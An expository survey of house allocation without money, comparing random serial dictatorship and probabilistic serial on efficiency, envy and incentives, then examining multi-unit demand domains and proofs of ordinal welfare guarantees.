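# House allocation when each agent wants several items: how welfare guarantees change

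## The one-item problem and its two standard mechanisms

House allocation is the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who rank them differently, without using money. The standard example is assigning university dormitory rooms, but the same problem arises with offices, parking spaces, public housing and time slots on a shared machine. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) started the literature with *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*. One difficulty they already stressed is that preferences are not known in advance and can be learned only by asking people, who may misstate them to get a better item.

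Most of the theory assumes unit demand, meaning that each person receives exactly one item. Many real problems don't fit this assumption, such as students taking several courses a term or sports teams drafting several players. The one-item theory is still the place to start, because it provides the guarantees that may or may not hold when people receive several items.

Suppose n students (the agents) need rooms and there are m = n rooms (the items). Each agent has a strict ranking of the items (no ties) that only she knows. A mechanism is a rule that takes the reported rankings and returns an allocation, or a lottery over allocations. Agents report only rankings because, as Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) point out in *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments*, expecting people to reveal how they compare lotteries is unrealistic in most applications.

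An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If two students would both gladly swap rooms, the allocation is not efficient. The same is true if three students would all gain by passing their rooms around in a circle. A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others report. A student can then fill in her form honestly without guessing what anyone else will write.

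### Serial dictatorship, with and without a lottery

In a serial dictatorship, agents choose one at a time in a fixed order. The first takes her favorite item, the second takes her favorite among what remains, and so on until the last agent gets the last item.

The result is always Pareto efficient. The first agent already has her favorite item, the second could only do better by taking the first agent's item, and the same argument applies to each later agent. The procedure is also strategyproof, because an agent's report affects neither her place in line nor the items left when her turn comes, so she can do no better than report her true preferences. Conversely, every Pareto efficient allocation is the outcome of a serial dictatorship for some order of the agents, a result that Manea (2009), in *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship*, takes from earlier work by Abdulkadiroğlu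 and Sönmez.

Two students who submit the same ranking must still get different rooms, and both agree on which room is better, so the one who gets the worse room can complain that the assignment is unfair. Feng and Coreno (2026) note in *Breaking Ties among Equals* that no deterministic mechanism avoids this, but a lottery can at least give the two students the same chances.

Random serial dictatorship (RSD), also known as random priority, is the simplest such lottery. It draws one of the n! orders of the agents uniformly at random and runs the serial dictatorship in that order. Universities often do this by giving each student, or group of students, a random time window in which to choose a room. RSD remains strategyproof because no agent can gain by misreporting under any order. It is also *ex-post* efficient, meaning that every allocation it can produce is Pareto efficient.

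### Probabilistic serial

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed a different mechanism, probabilistic serial (PS). It first computes each agent's chances of getting each item, then draws an allocation.

The mechanism treats each item as a cake consisting of one unit of probability. At every moment from time 0 to time 1, each agent eats from her favorite unfinished cake at a speed of one unit per unit of time, switching to her next favorite when that cake runs out. By time 1 each agent has eaten one unit and all n cakes are gone. The share of an item that an agent has eaten becomes her probability of receiving it. The agents only submit rankings, as they do under RSD, and the mechanism calculates the eating from those rankings.

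### A four-agent example

Bogomolnaia and Moulin compared the two mechanisms on a small example that has since become standard. Agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c.

Take agent 1 under RSD. She has a 1/4 chance of each place in line.

- If she is first, she takes a.
- If she is second, she loses a only when agent 2 went first. So she gets a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3.
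- If she is third, a and b are both gone, and she takes c.
- If she is last, a and b are gone and so is one of c and d. The agent just before her took d if it was agent 3 or 4 and c if it was agent 2, so agent 1 gets c with probability 2/3 and d with probability 1/3.

Adding up, she gets a with probability 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, b with 1/12, c with 5/12 and d with 1/12.

Under PS, agents 1 and 2 start on a while agents 3 and 4 start on b. Both items run out at time 1/2. Agents 1 and 2 would turn to b next, but it is gone, so they share c, and agents 3 and 4 share d.

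| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD, agents 1 and 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| RSD, agents 3 and 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| PS, agents 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| PS, agents 3 and 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Every agent should prefer PS here. Her chance of getting her top choice rises from 5/12 to 6/12, her chance of getting one of her top two stays at 6/12, and her chance of avoiding her last choice rises from 11/12 to 1. The PS lottery therefore stochastically dominates the other, meaning that for every rank it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome of that rank or better. A dominant lottery yields at least as much expected utility under every utility function that fits the agent's ranking, so the comparison doesn't depend on how strong her preferences are.

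A random assignment (a table like the ones above) is ordinally efficient if no other random assignment dominates it for every agent. The RSD table is not ordinally efficient, even though each of the 24 possible orders leads to a Pareto efficient allocation, because agents can gain by trading chances across orders. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, agent 2 gets b, and in the order 3, 4, 1, 2, agent 4 gets a. Agent 2 prefers a to b and agent 4 prefers b to a, so both would gain by trading those chances before the draw. They can't make this trade after the draw, because no single order gives b to agent 2 and a to agent 4. If agents 1 and 2 each trade their 1/12 of b for 1/12 of a, and their 1/12 of d for 1/12 of c, with agents 3 and 4 on the other side of the trades, the result is the PS table.

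Bogomolnaia and Moulin turned this into a general test, which Manea restates. A random assignment is ordinally efficient if and only if it leaves no cycle of trades in probability that every participant would welcome. PS assignments always pass this test. If an agent ate some of item y while preferring item x, then x must have run out before she started on y. A cycle of welcome trades would therefore require an item to run out before itself, which is impossible.

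RSD can fail this way only with four or more agents, but Manea proved that the fraction of preference profiles at which RSD is ordinally efficient goes to zero as n grows. This result measures how often some efficiency is lost, not how much, and there is some reason to think the loss can be modest. Che and Kojima showed that RSD and PS become equivalent as the number of copies of each item grows, a condition closer to school seats than to dormitory rooms. Pathak ran both mechanisms on data from New York City's school placement and found about 50% of students better off under PS and about 6% better off under RSD. Hosseini, Larson and Cohen (2018), reviewing that work in *Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule*, note that the difference in efficiency was nevertheless small.

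### From chances to an actual allocation

The university must still turn the table of probabilities into an assignment of rooms. It cannot draw a room for each student separately, because in the PS table above, agents 1 and 2 would both get item a with probability 1/4.

The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem solves this problem. It shows that any n × n table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1 is a weighted average of tables that contain only 0s and 1s, with a single 1 in each row and each column. Each of these 0–1 tables is an actual allocation, and the weights serve as the probabilities of a lottery, so a lottery over allocations can implement any table of one-item probabilities. A coin toss is enough to implement the PS table. On heads, agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 get a, c, b and d; on tails, they get c, a, d and b.

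A simple procedure finds such a lottery in general. Each round picks an allocation that uses only positive entries of the table (one always exists), gives it a weight equal to the smallest entry it uses, and subtracts that weight from every entry it uses. Each round reduces at least one positive entry to zero, so the process ends.

More than one lottery can implement the same table, and the choice can affect efficiency. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez give a table, for the same four agents, in which agents 1 and 4 each receive a or c with equal probability, and agents 2 and 3 each receive b or d with equal probability. One lottery that implements this table uses only Pareto efficient allocations, while another uses only inefficient ones. If a table is ordinally efficient, as every table PS produces is, all lotteries that implement it use only Pareto efficient allocations. If one used an inefficient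 allocation, replacing that allocation with a better one would yield a table that dominates the original.

### Envy

The natural fairness test for lotteries is envy-freeness. A random assignment is envy-free if, under each agent's own ranking, her lottery stochastically dominates or equals every other agent's lottery. The assignments in both tables of the four-agent example are envy-free.

RSD does not pass in general, which surprises many people. Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free*, report that colleagues they asked quickly reached the wrong conclusion, and that Wikipedia's article on the mechanism had it wrong as late as 2023. Three agents are enough for a counterexample. Let X rank the items a, b, c; let Y rank them b, a, c; and let Z rank them a, c, b. The six orders give:

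| Order | X gets | Y gets | Z gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | a | b | c |
| X, Z, Y | a | b | c |
| Y, X, Z | a | b | c |
| Y, Z, X | c | b | a |
| Z, X, Y | b | c | a |
| Z, Y, X | c | b | a |

X gets a or b, her first and second choices, in four of the six orders, while Y gets b in five. If X likes b almost as much as a and has no use for c, she prefers Y's lottery to her own and values it up to 5/4 times as much.

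Strategyproofness means that X can't gain by reporting Y's ranking, but it doesn't follow that X likes her own lottery at least as much as Y's, because reporting Y's ranking would not get her Y's lottery. Y does so well because nobody else goes for b first, and that would no longer be true if X reported the same ranking.

The envy is limited, which we can show by pairing each order in which X precedes Y with the order that swaps them. In the first order, X values her own item at least as much as Y's. In the second, Y chooses from the same set that X faced in the first, so X values Y's item no more than the one she took in the first. Over the pair, Y's items are therefore worth at most twice as much to X as her own. Connor and colleagues lowered this bound from 2 to √2, about 1.414, and earlier examples show that it cannot go lower. RSD also meets a weaker standard, under which no agent's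 lottery is strictly dominated by another agent's.

PS is envy-free at every profile. Until the last of an agent's k favorite items runs out, at time t, she eats nothing else, so she collects t units of them, and nobody eating at the same speed can collect more. With X, Y and Z, PS gives X chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at a, b and c, and gives Y a 3/4 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c. X now has a 3/4 chance of getting one of her top two items, a and b, the same chance Y has of getting one of them. But Y's chance of her favorite item has fallen from 5/6 to 3/4, so Y would have preferred RSD. In this case neither mechanism dominates the other.

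### Incentives

Under PS, honesty is no longer always best. Suppose Y, whose true ranking is b, a, c, reports a, b, c instead. All three agents now eat a, which runs out at time 1/3. X and Y then share b until time 5/6, and everyone finishes on c. Y ends up with a 1/3 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c. When she reported truthfully, she got b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. Lying lowers her chance of getting her favorite item from 3/4 to 1/2 but raises her chance of getting one of her top two from 3/4 to 5/6. If b is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, lying increases her expected value whenever a is worth more than 3/4.

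The lie benefits the agent under some utility functions but not others, so the lottery it produces does not dominate the honest one. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that when each agent receives one item, no lie under PS yields a lottery that strictly dominates the one from reporting honestly, a property called weak strategyproofness. In *Convex Strategyproofness with an Application to the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism*, Balbuzanov proved the somewhat stronger result that, whatever the others report, telling the truth is best for at least one utility function consistent with the agent's ranking. This guarantee is still much weaker than RSD's, under which telling the truth is best for every such function.

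RSD is strategyproof but neither ordinally efficient nor envy-free in general, while PS is ordinally efficient and envy-free but not strategyproof. *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment* (2026) still describes the choice between them this way. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with four or more agents, no strategyproof mechanism can be ordinally efficient and also give agents with the same ranking the same lottery. Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency*, showed that no strategyproof mechanism can be both *ex-post* efficient and envy-free.

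Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues (2014), in *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, proved that, with as many items as agents, PS is the only mechanism satisfying a condition they call ordinal fairness. It requires that if an agent has any chance of receiving an item, her chance of getting that item or better is no higher than any other agent's, with each agent judging by her own ranking. The natural candidates for characterizing RSD were *ex-post* efficiency, strategyproofness and equal lotteries for equal rankings. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, proved that these properties single out RSD with two or three agents and two or more items, and with four agents and four items, but in no larger case. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, characterized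 RSD for every size by replacing strategyproofness with a stronger condition, under which an allocation must not become less likely when every agent ranks her part of it at least as high as before.

### More than one item each

Both mechanisms extend naturally to agents who want K items. Under RSD, each agent can take her best available bundle, or set of items, when her turn comes, but an early agent may now take K items that K different agents wanted. Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011) studied this version in *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, after showing that when each agent gets one item, both mechanisms leave, in expectation, roughly half the agents or more at least as well off as in any given allocation. Under PS, agents can keep eating until they have K units each, but a table of probabilities for single items doesn't determine which items an agent gets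 together, and the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem does not extend to arbitrary tables of probabilities for whole bundles. How much of the efficiency, fairness and protection against lying remains when each agent takes K items?

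## What it means to want several items

An agent's ranking of individual items is enough to settle every comparison she could face when she gets one item, but not when she gets several. A theorem about multi-unit demand has to specify how many items an agent may receive and how she compares bundles, and researchers have made different choices on both.

### How many items each agent may receive

In the simplest model, each of the n agents receives exactly K items and there are m = nK items. Bhalgat and colleagues analyzed RSD with bundles of exactly K items, although in their introduction they refer to bundles of K or fewer. Hatfield (2009), in *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations*, also required each agent to fill her quota exactly, as when a department must give every lecturer three courses.

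Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, let each agent receive at most K items, rather than exactly K. The difference matters when someone prefers a smaller bundle, such as a student who would rather take three courses than four. If everyone always wants more items, up to K, and m = nK, every Pareto efficient allocation gives each agent exactly K anyway. If someone had fewer, at least one item would be unassigned, and she could take it without harming anybody.

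*Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (Pápai, 2001) and *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems* (Ehlers and Klaus, 2003) set no limit on how many items an agent may receive, so a serial dictatorship can give every item to the first agent.

Quotas can also differ between agents. *Multiple Assignment Problems under Lexicographic Preferences* (Hosseini and Larson, 2019) allows a planner to set them by seniority, or to give more items to agents who choose late. *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First* (Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second idea with three items and two agents. If Ann picks before Bob, it seems best that she takes one item and he takes two. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen, 2026) uses individual quotas that add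 up to m.

In the last model, items come in types and each agent receives one of each. *Probabilistic Serial Mechanism for Multi-Type Resource Allocation* (Guo, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gives as examples houses and cars, or the papers and time slots in a seminar class. *Swap Bounded Envy* (Echenique, Goel and Lee, 2025) uses the example of students who each need a dormitory room every year for four years. Each student receives four rooms but has no use for two in the same year.

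Results for agents who each receive exactly K items don't always hold when each agent must receive one room per year. Echenique and colleagues studied procedures in which agents take turns picking one item per round. They proved that these procedures keep envy within certain limits if agents can pick any K items, but not if each round offers only the rooms for one year. If there are fewer years than students, one student may pick later than another in every year.

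### How agents compare bundles

Suppose an agent ranks four items a, b, c, d and will receive two of them. There are six possible bundles.

The most restrictive common assumption is that preferences are lexicographic: an agent compares the best items in two bundles first, and considers the next best only if those are the same. An agent who ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d then ranks the pairs {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c}, {b,d}, {c,d}. Hosseini and Larson give the example of an instructor who needs three teaching assistants and wants Alice to handle the most important task. The instructor prefers any team with Alice to any team without her.

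Additive preferences, under which a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, are more general than lexicographic ones. Values of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for items a, b, c and d reproduce the lexicographic ranking, because each item is worth more than all the lower ones together. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, {a,d} and {b,c} are both worth 5. With values of 10, 9, 8 and 1, {b,c} is worth 17 and {a,d} is worth 11. Kojima (2009) extended PS to agents who receive several items in *Random assignment of multiple indivisible objects*. *Random assignment of indivisible goods under constraints* describes that extension as one for additive preferences.

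Responsive preferences are more general still. Roth (1985) introduced them in a study of colleges that each admit several students. An agent has responsive preferences if replacing an item in her bundle with a higher-ranked one always makes the bundle better. If she ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d, she must prefer {a,b} to {a,c}. But moving from {a,d} to {b,c} replaces a with a worse item and d with a better one, so responsiveness does not determine which bundle she prefers. Roth makes the same point about a college that could admit its first and fourth choices or its second and third.

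In this small case, responsiveness leaves only the comparison between {a,d} and {b,c} open, so just two of the 720 possible rankings of the six bundles are responsive. An agent who compares the best items first ranks {a,d} higher, while one who compares the worst items first ranks {b,c} higher. *Preference extension rules for ranking sets of alternatives with a fixed cardinality* characterizes a class of such lexicographic rules by responsiveness and the requirement that the names of the items not matter.

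With three items per agent, preferences can be responsive without being additive. Suppose an agent ranks six items from a (best) to f (worst). She may prefer {a,d,e} to {b,c,e} and also prefer {b,c,f} to {a,d,f}. Additive item values can't produce both preferences, because the first requires a and d together to be worth more than b and c together, and the second requires the opposite. Responsiveness permits both, since neither preference is between bundles that differ in only one item.

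The widest domain allows any ranking of the K-item bundles, including the following two cases.

- **Complements:** c is a lecture course and d is its lab, and neither is any use without the other. A student may then put {c,d} first, even though she ranks both below a and b as single courses.
- **Substitutes:** a and b are goalkeepers, and a team can field only one at a time. Its manager may then prefer {a,c} to {a,b}, despite ranking b above c.

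Neither agent has responsive preferences. When preferences are responsive, items can affect each other's value, but replacing one item with another that the agent prefers on its own never makes the bundle worse.

The major results combine these assumptions in different ways:

| Work | Items per agent | Preferences over bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalgat and colleagues | exactly K | any ranking |
| Hatfield | exactly K | responsive |
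| Root and Ahn | at most K | any strict ranking |
| Pápai | no limit | any strict ranking |
| Hosseini and Larson | individual quotas | lexicographic |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | individual quotas | additive, or with falling value for each extra item |
| Kojima | several | additive |
| Echenique and colleagues | exactly K, or one of each type | responsive |
| Guo and colleagues | one of each type | any strict ranking, or lexicographic |

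The choice of domain affects whether an allocation is efficient. Suppose X and Y both rank four items in the order a, b, c, d, and X has {a,d} while Y has {b,c}. If X's values are 10, 9, 8 and 1 and Y's are 8, 4, 2 and 1, both gain by exchanging bundles, since X's total value rises from 11 to 17 and Y's from 6 to 9. Two agents who submit the same ranking never have a reason to trade when each holds one item, but they may when each holds two, and their rankings of single items don't show whether they do.

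### How much agents have to report

A full ranking of bundles quickly becomes too long to write down. Twenty items form 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five. If agents may take five or fewer, there are 21,700 possible bundles, counting the empty one. In the type model, five types of four items each give only 4⁵ = 1,024 bundles. That is still far more than anyone would rank by hand, so systems for allocating university courses rely on shorter reports, which introduce some errors.

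Serial dictatorship avoids most of this burden if agents choose in person. Each agent names one bundle, and nobody needs to know how she would have ranked the others. With 20 items and four agents taking five each, the first agent chooses among 15,504 bundles, the second among 3,003 and the third among 252. The last agent gets the remaining five items. Bhalgat and colleagues assume that every agent has a complete ranking of bundles, but this procedure doesn't require anyone to produce it.

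If preferences are responsive, an agent's written report can be short. Her best available bundle is always her K highest-ranked remaining items, because she could improve any other bundle by swapping in one of those items. A ranking of 20 items is therefore enough to run a serial dictatorship, although it doesn't show whether she prefers {a,d} or {b,c}. Under one of the mechanisms Caragiannis and colleagues propose, an agent with a quota of five reports even less, naming only her five favorite items in no particular order.

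### Splitting each agent into K copies

Replacing each agent with K copies of herself, each of whom wants one item, would let us apply the one-item theory directly, but it creates three problems.

Splitting an agent into copies that each take one item can't express complements. Suppose a student wants a lecture course together with its lab and has no use for either alone. Her two copies rank the lecture and the lab highest. If another student takes the lab after her first copy has taken the lecture, she ends up with a lecture she can't use and some third course. She would have been better off with two unrelated courses, but no ranking of single courses can express that.

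Even with responsive preferences, an agent can compete with herself. Suppose X ranks the items a, b, c, d and Y ranks them b, c, d, a. Each agent is represented by two copies, and the copies choose in the order X, Y, X, Y.

| | X's first copy | Y's first copy | X's second copy | Y's second copy | X's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is honest | a | b | c | d | {a,c} |
| X's first copy asks for b | b | c | a | d | {a,b} |

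Y ranks a last, so X's first copy competes for a only with her second copy. If the first copy takes a, X loses b to Y and gains nothing in return. If it asks for b instead, a is still available when her second copy chooses, and X gets her two favorite items.

This is consistent with the theorem that serial dictatorship is strategyproof when each agent gets one item. The copy that lies loses, since it gets b rather than a, but the other copy gains, since it gets a rather than c. The theorem assumes the two copies are different people, whereas here the same person keeps both items.

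An allocation that is Pareto efficient for the copies also may not be Pareto efficient for the agents. In the earlier example, X had {a,d}, Y had {b,c}, and both wanted to exchange bundles, so the allocation was not efficient for them. It is efficient for their four copies, because all four share the same ranking and any trade among them makes at least one worse off.

Roth found similar failures in college admissions, where students rank colleges and colleges rank students. Earlier authors had treated a college with several places as several colleges with one place each. That works for finding stable matchings, in which no college and student would both rather have each other than what they got. But it had led people, including Roth, to assume that results about colleges with one place also hold for those with several.

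One such result is that no matching can be strictly better for every college than the best stable matching for colleges. In Roth's counterexample, one college has two places and two others have one each. The best stable matching gives the larger college its third and fourth choices and each of the others its second choice. A different matching gives the larger college its second and fourth choices and the others their first, so all three colleges gain. If the larger college is treated as two one-place copies, one copy does not gain, because it has the fourth-choice student in both matchings. The larger college can also obtain the better matching by misreporting its preferences, and Roth proved that no procedure that always produces stable matchings makes honest reporting always best for colleges.

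When items come in types, one could instead split the problem itself and run a separate lottery for each type. Guo and colleagues show that this can waste opportunities too. Two agents each receive one food and one drink, and they agree on which food and which drink is better. Agent 1 cares more about the food and agent 2 more about the drink. Two separate fair lotteries give each agent each of the four possible bundles with probability 1/4. A joint lottery can do better:

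- With probability 1/2, agent 1 gets the better food and agent 2 the better drink.
- With probability 1/4, agent 1 gets the better item of both types.
- With probability 1/4, agent 2 does.

Each agent keeps her 1/4 chance of getting her favorite bundle, and her 1/4 chance of getting her third choice becomes an additional 1/4 chance of getting her second.

### Narrow and wide domains

An impossibility theorem is stronger when it holds on a narrow domain. If no mechanism can meet a set of requirements when agents have responsive preferences, none can meet them when agents may rank bundles in any way, because those rankings include the responsive ones. Hatfield uses this argument to extend his negative results from responsive preferences to broader classes of preferences. Pápai had shown that only sequential dictatorships meet a few basic requirements when any strict ranking is allowed, and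 Ehlers and Klaus strengthened the case by reaching much the same conclusion on a smaller domain.

An impossibility result may no longer hold when agents' preferences are restricted. Guo and colleagues proved that if agents may rank bundles in any order, no mechanism for their type model can guarantee ordinal efficiency, envy-freeness, and probabilities that a lottery over actual allocations can implement. For lexicographic preferences, they constructed a mechanism that guarantees all three.

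Positive results carry over in the opposite direction, from a wide domain to every narrower one inside it. Hosseini and Larson proved that serial dictatorship with individual quotas is efficient, compared with other allocations of the same number of items, if preferences are lexicographic, and that it can fail to be efficient more generally. Suppose agent 1 picks one of three items, a, b and c, and agent 2 gets the other two. Agent 1 values them at 4, 3 and 2, so she picks a, but she would rather have {b,c}. If agent 2 values them at 5, 2 and 1, he would rather have a. Both would gain by trading, so the guarantee already fails for additive preferences. With lexicographic preferences, agent 1 would never give up a for the other two.

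## Welfare guarantees when each agent gets one item

An allocation can be Pareto efficient even if nearly every agent would do better under some other allocation, as long as one agent would do worse. Bhalgat and colleagues therefore studied how much welfare RSD and PS achieve compared with the best possible result, and proved the first such bounds for either mechanism.

### Measuring welfare from rankings

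Comparing the total utility a mechanism gives agents with the largest possible total provides no useful welfare guarantee if utilities can be any numbers. Suppose 100 students rank the rooms in the same order. One of them values the best room at a million, and every other value is between 0 and 1. Under RSD she gets that room only if she is first in line, which has a 1 in 100 chance, so about 99% of the possible value is lost on average.

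Other mechanisms that use only rankings have the same problem, because the rankings don't show which student has the extreme value. Whatever lottery a mechanism uses here, at least one student has a chance of 1/100 or less of getting the best room, and she may be the one who values it at a million. With n students, no such mechanism can guarantee more than about 1/n of the best total. In *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, Chakrabarty and Swamy (2013) therefore dismiss this standard as too strong for any mechanism, random or not.

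Bhalgat and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The first uses agents' rankings instead of utilities. It compares the mechanism's allocation with a benchmark allocation that the mechanism doesn't know, and counts an agent as satisfied if they like their item at least as much as their benchmark item. A mechanism has an **ordinal welfare factor** of α if the expected number of satisfied agents is at least αn for all possible rankings and benchmarks. The guarantee therefore holds against any allocation a planner with full information would have chosen, for whatever reason.

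The **linear welfare factor** is also based on utilities, but with each utility set by rank. An agent's first choice is worth 1 to her, her second (n − 1)/n, and so on down to 1/n for her last. The factor is the worst-case ratio of the mechanism's expected total utility to the largest possible total.

### Why no mechanism can guarantee much more than half

Suppose all n agents rank the items in the same order, and draw the benchmark uniformly at random. Now consider any allocation the mechanism might choose. The agent with the best item is certainly satisfied. The agent with the second-best item is satisfied unless the benchmark gives her the best one, so her chance is (n − 1)/n. The chances continue to fall in this way until the agent with the worst item, who is satisfied only if the benchmark gives her that same item, which has probability 1/n. The expected number of satisfied agents is

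(n + (n − 1) + … + 1)/n = (n + 1)/2.

This number is the same for every allocation, and so for every lottery over allocations. Since it is an average over benchmarks, any mechanism satisfies at most (n + 1)/2 agents against at least one of them. No mechanism can therefore have an ordinal welfare factor above 1/2 + 1/(2n). With 100 agents, the limit is 50.5 satisfied agents. The limit holds even for a mechanism that has everyone's true ranking.

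Majority voting also suggests a factor of one half. An allocation is popular if, in a vote against any other allocation, at least as many agents strictly prefer it as strictly prefer the alternative. So for any benchmark allocation, at least half the agents do at least as well under a popular one. But a popular allocation need not exist. If three agents share the same ranking, any allocation loses by two votes to one to another that moves two agents up a place and the third to the bottom. A popular lottery over allocations does always exist, as Chakrabarty and Swamy note, so a factor of one half is always possible in principle. RSD comes very close to that factor and is also strategyproof.

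### The proof for random serial dictatorship

The rankings and a benchmark are fixed, and the agents arrive in random order. An agent is called dead if she is still waiting but her benchmark item and every item she likes better are already gone. An agent who is not dead when she arrives gets her benchmark item or something better, so the proof needs to bound the number of dead agents at every step.

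Every dead agent is a waiting agent whose benchmark item is gone, so it is enough to bound the expected number of such waiting agents. Let L(t) be this number after t arrivals. The next agent to arrive is equally likely to be any of the n − t waiting agents, so she is dead with probability at most L(t)/(n − t).

Whether an agent is still waiting and whether her benchmark item is gone are not independent events. If she arrives late, someone else has an early place that could have been hers, and that person may take her benchmark item. After t arrivals, exactly t items are gone, each of them some agent's benchmark item, and any given agent is still waiting with probability (n − t)/n. If the two events were independent, L(t) would equal t(n − t)/n, and the next arrival would be dead with probability at most t/n. This bound is almost right, but Bhalgat and colleagues point out that it fails in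 some instances.

They solved this by comparing orders in which one agent, A, moves through all n positions while the other agents stay in the same relative order.

- In n − t of these positions, A is still waiting after t arrivals. The first t agents are the same in every case, so A's benchmark item is gone in all of these cases or in none.
- Suppose it is gone in all of them. Now move A into any of the first t + 1 positions. The first t + 1 arrivals then consist of A and the same t agents as before, and A's benchmark item is still gone once they have all chosen.

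The second step relies on the fact that every item taken in the original order is still taken after an agent is inserted into the line. Everyone behind A moves back one place. When one of these agents chooses, all the items that the agents ahead of her took in the original order are gone, and perhaps one more. If the item she originally took is still there, it is her favorite of those remaining, so she takes it. Otherwise someone else already has it. Connor and colleagues use the same fact to prove that RSD is √2-envy-free.

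So for every n − t orders in which A is waiting and her item is gone after t arrivals, there are at least t + 1 orders in which A has arrived and her item is gone after t + 1 arrivals. Adding this up over all agents bounds L(t). After t + 1 arrivals, t + 1 benchmark items are gone. On average, L(t + 1) of them are the benchmark items of agents who are still waiting, and the rest are those of agents who have arrived. The comparison shows that the rest number at least L(t) × (t + 1)/(n − t), which gives

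L(t) × (t + 1)/(n − t) + L(t + 1) ≤ t + 1.

Since only one agent arrives at a time, and items never come back, L can fall by at most one per arrival. Replacing L(t + 1) with L(t) − 1 and rearranging gives

L(t)/(n − t) ≤ (t + 2)/(n + 1).

The next arrival is therefore dead with probability at most (t + 2)/(n + 1), slightly more than the t/n from the shortcut. Summing over all arrivals shows that the expected number of satisfied agents is more than n/2 − 1. With 100 agents, RSD satisfies at least 49 on average, and no mechanism can guarantee more than 50.5.

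The proof depends on each arriving agent taking only one item. When each agent takes K items, t agents can take items from up to Kt benchmark bundles, and the guarantee falls to the order of 1/K.

### The shorter proof for probabilistic serial

Suppose an agent's benchmark item runs out at time s under PS. Until then, she eats only that item or ones she likes better, so her chance of being satisfied is at least s. Each item is the benchmark item of exactly one agent, so the expected number of satisfied agents is at least the sum of the times at which the n items run out.

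The n agents together eat n units per unit of time, so they need at least j/n units of time to finish j items. The sum is therefore at least

(1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2.

For every n, the ordinal welfare factor of PS equals the upper limit for all mechanisms. The guarantee proved for RSD is less than one and a half agents below that limit.

PS is not always better, though. In the earlier envy example, X ranks the items a, b, c, Y ranks them b, a, c, and Z ranks them a, c, b. PS satisfies 9/4 agents on average whether the benchmark gives a to X, b to Y and c to Z, or b to X, c to Y and a to Z. RSD satisfies 7/3 on average under the first benchmark and 13/6 under the second.

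### Why the order must be random

No deterministic mechanism can guarantee an ordinal welfare factor above 1/n, where n is the number of agents. If all agents rank the items the same way, any allocation the mechanism chooses can be compared with a benchmark that gives the worst item to the agent who had the best and moves everyone else up by one item. Only that one agent prefers the mechanism's allocation to the benchmark. Chakrabarty and Swamy use identical rankings to show that the factor is 1/n for top trading cycles, a deterministic mechanism in which agents start with provisional items and trade them in cycles.

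One could object that a fixed order does no real harm in this example, since agents with identical rankings can only trade places. But a fixed order can also do badly when nearly everyone could have had her first choice. Bhalgat and colleagues describe an instance of this kind, and the following version has five agents who choose in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5:

| Agent | Ranking begins | Benchmark | Gets |
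|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, e | e | a |
| 2 | a, b, e | a | b |
| 3 | b, c, e | b | c |
| 4 | c, d, e | c | d |
| 5 | d, e | d | e |

Agent 1 takes a, which pushes agent 2 to b, which pushes agent 3 to c, and so on. Four agents could have had their first choice, but only agent 1 gets hers. With n agents in the same pattern, this order still satisfies only one.

A random order almost always breaks the chain. Agent 3 loses b only if agents 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order, which has probability 1/6. In general, agent i loses her first choice to the chain only if agents 1 to i arrive in that order, which has probability 1/i!. The expected number of unsatisfied agents is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + … ≈ 0.72, however long the chain is.

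Fixed orders do so badly because an agent who loses her benchmark item still takes another item, which someone else may need. If she left with nothing, every order would satisfy at least half the agents, because a different satisfied agent would have taken each unsatisfied agent's item. A random order would then satisfy about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Bhalgat and colleagues obtained this figure by adapting their RSD proof, and the adapted proof recovers a well-known result of Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani about matching items that arrive one at a time.

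If we knew the agents' utilities, we could do better than choosing an order at random. In an example from Caragiannis, Mehlhorn and Rathi's *Welfare-Optimal Serial Dictatorships have Polynomial Query Complexity* (2024), agent 1 values item a at 9 and item b at 1, while agent 2 values them at 10 and 8. The total is 17 if agent 1 chooses first and 11 if agent 2 does, so a random order gives 14 on average. *Optimizing over Serial Dictatorships* (2022) proves that some order always achieves the largest possible total. But finding that order requires information about utilities, which agents could misreport to get an earlier turn. Caragiannis, Mehlhorn and Rathi use payments so that agents report truthfully. Without payments, a random order protects against the worst orders without requiring that information.

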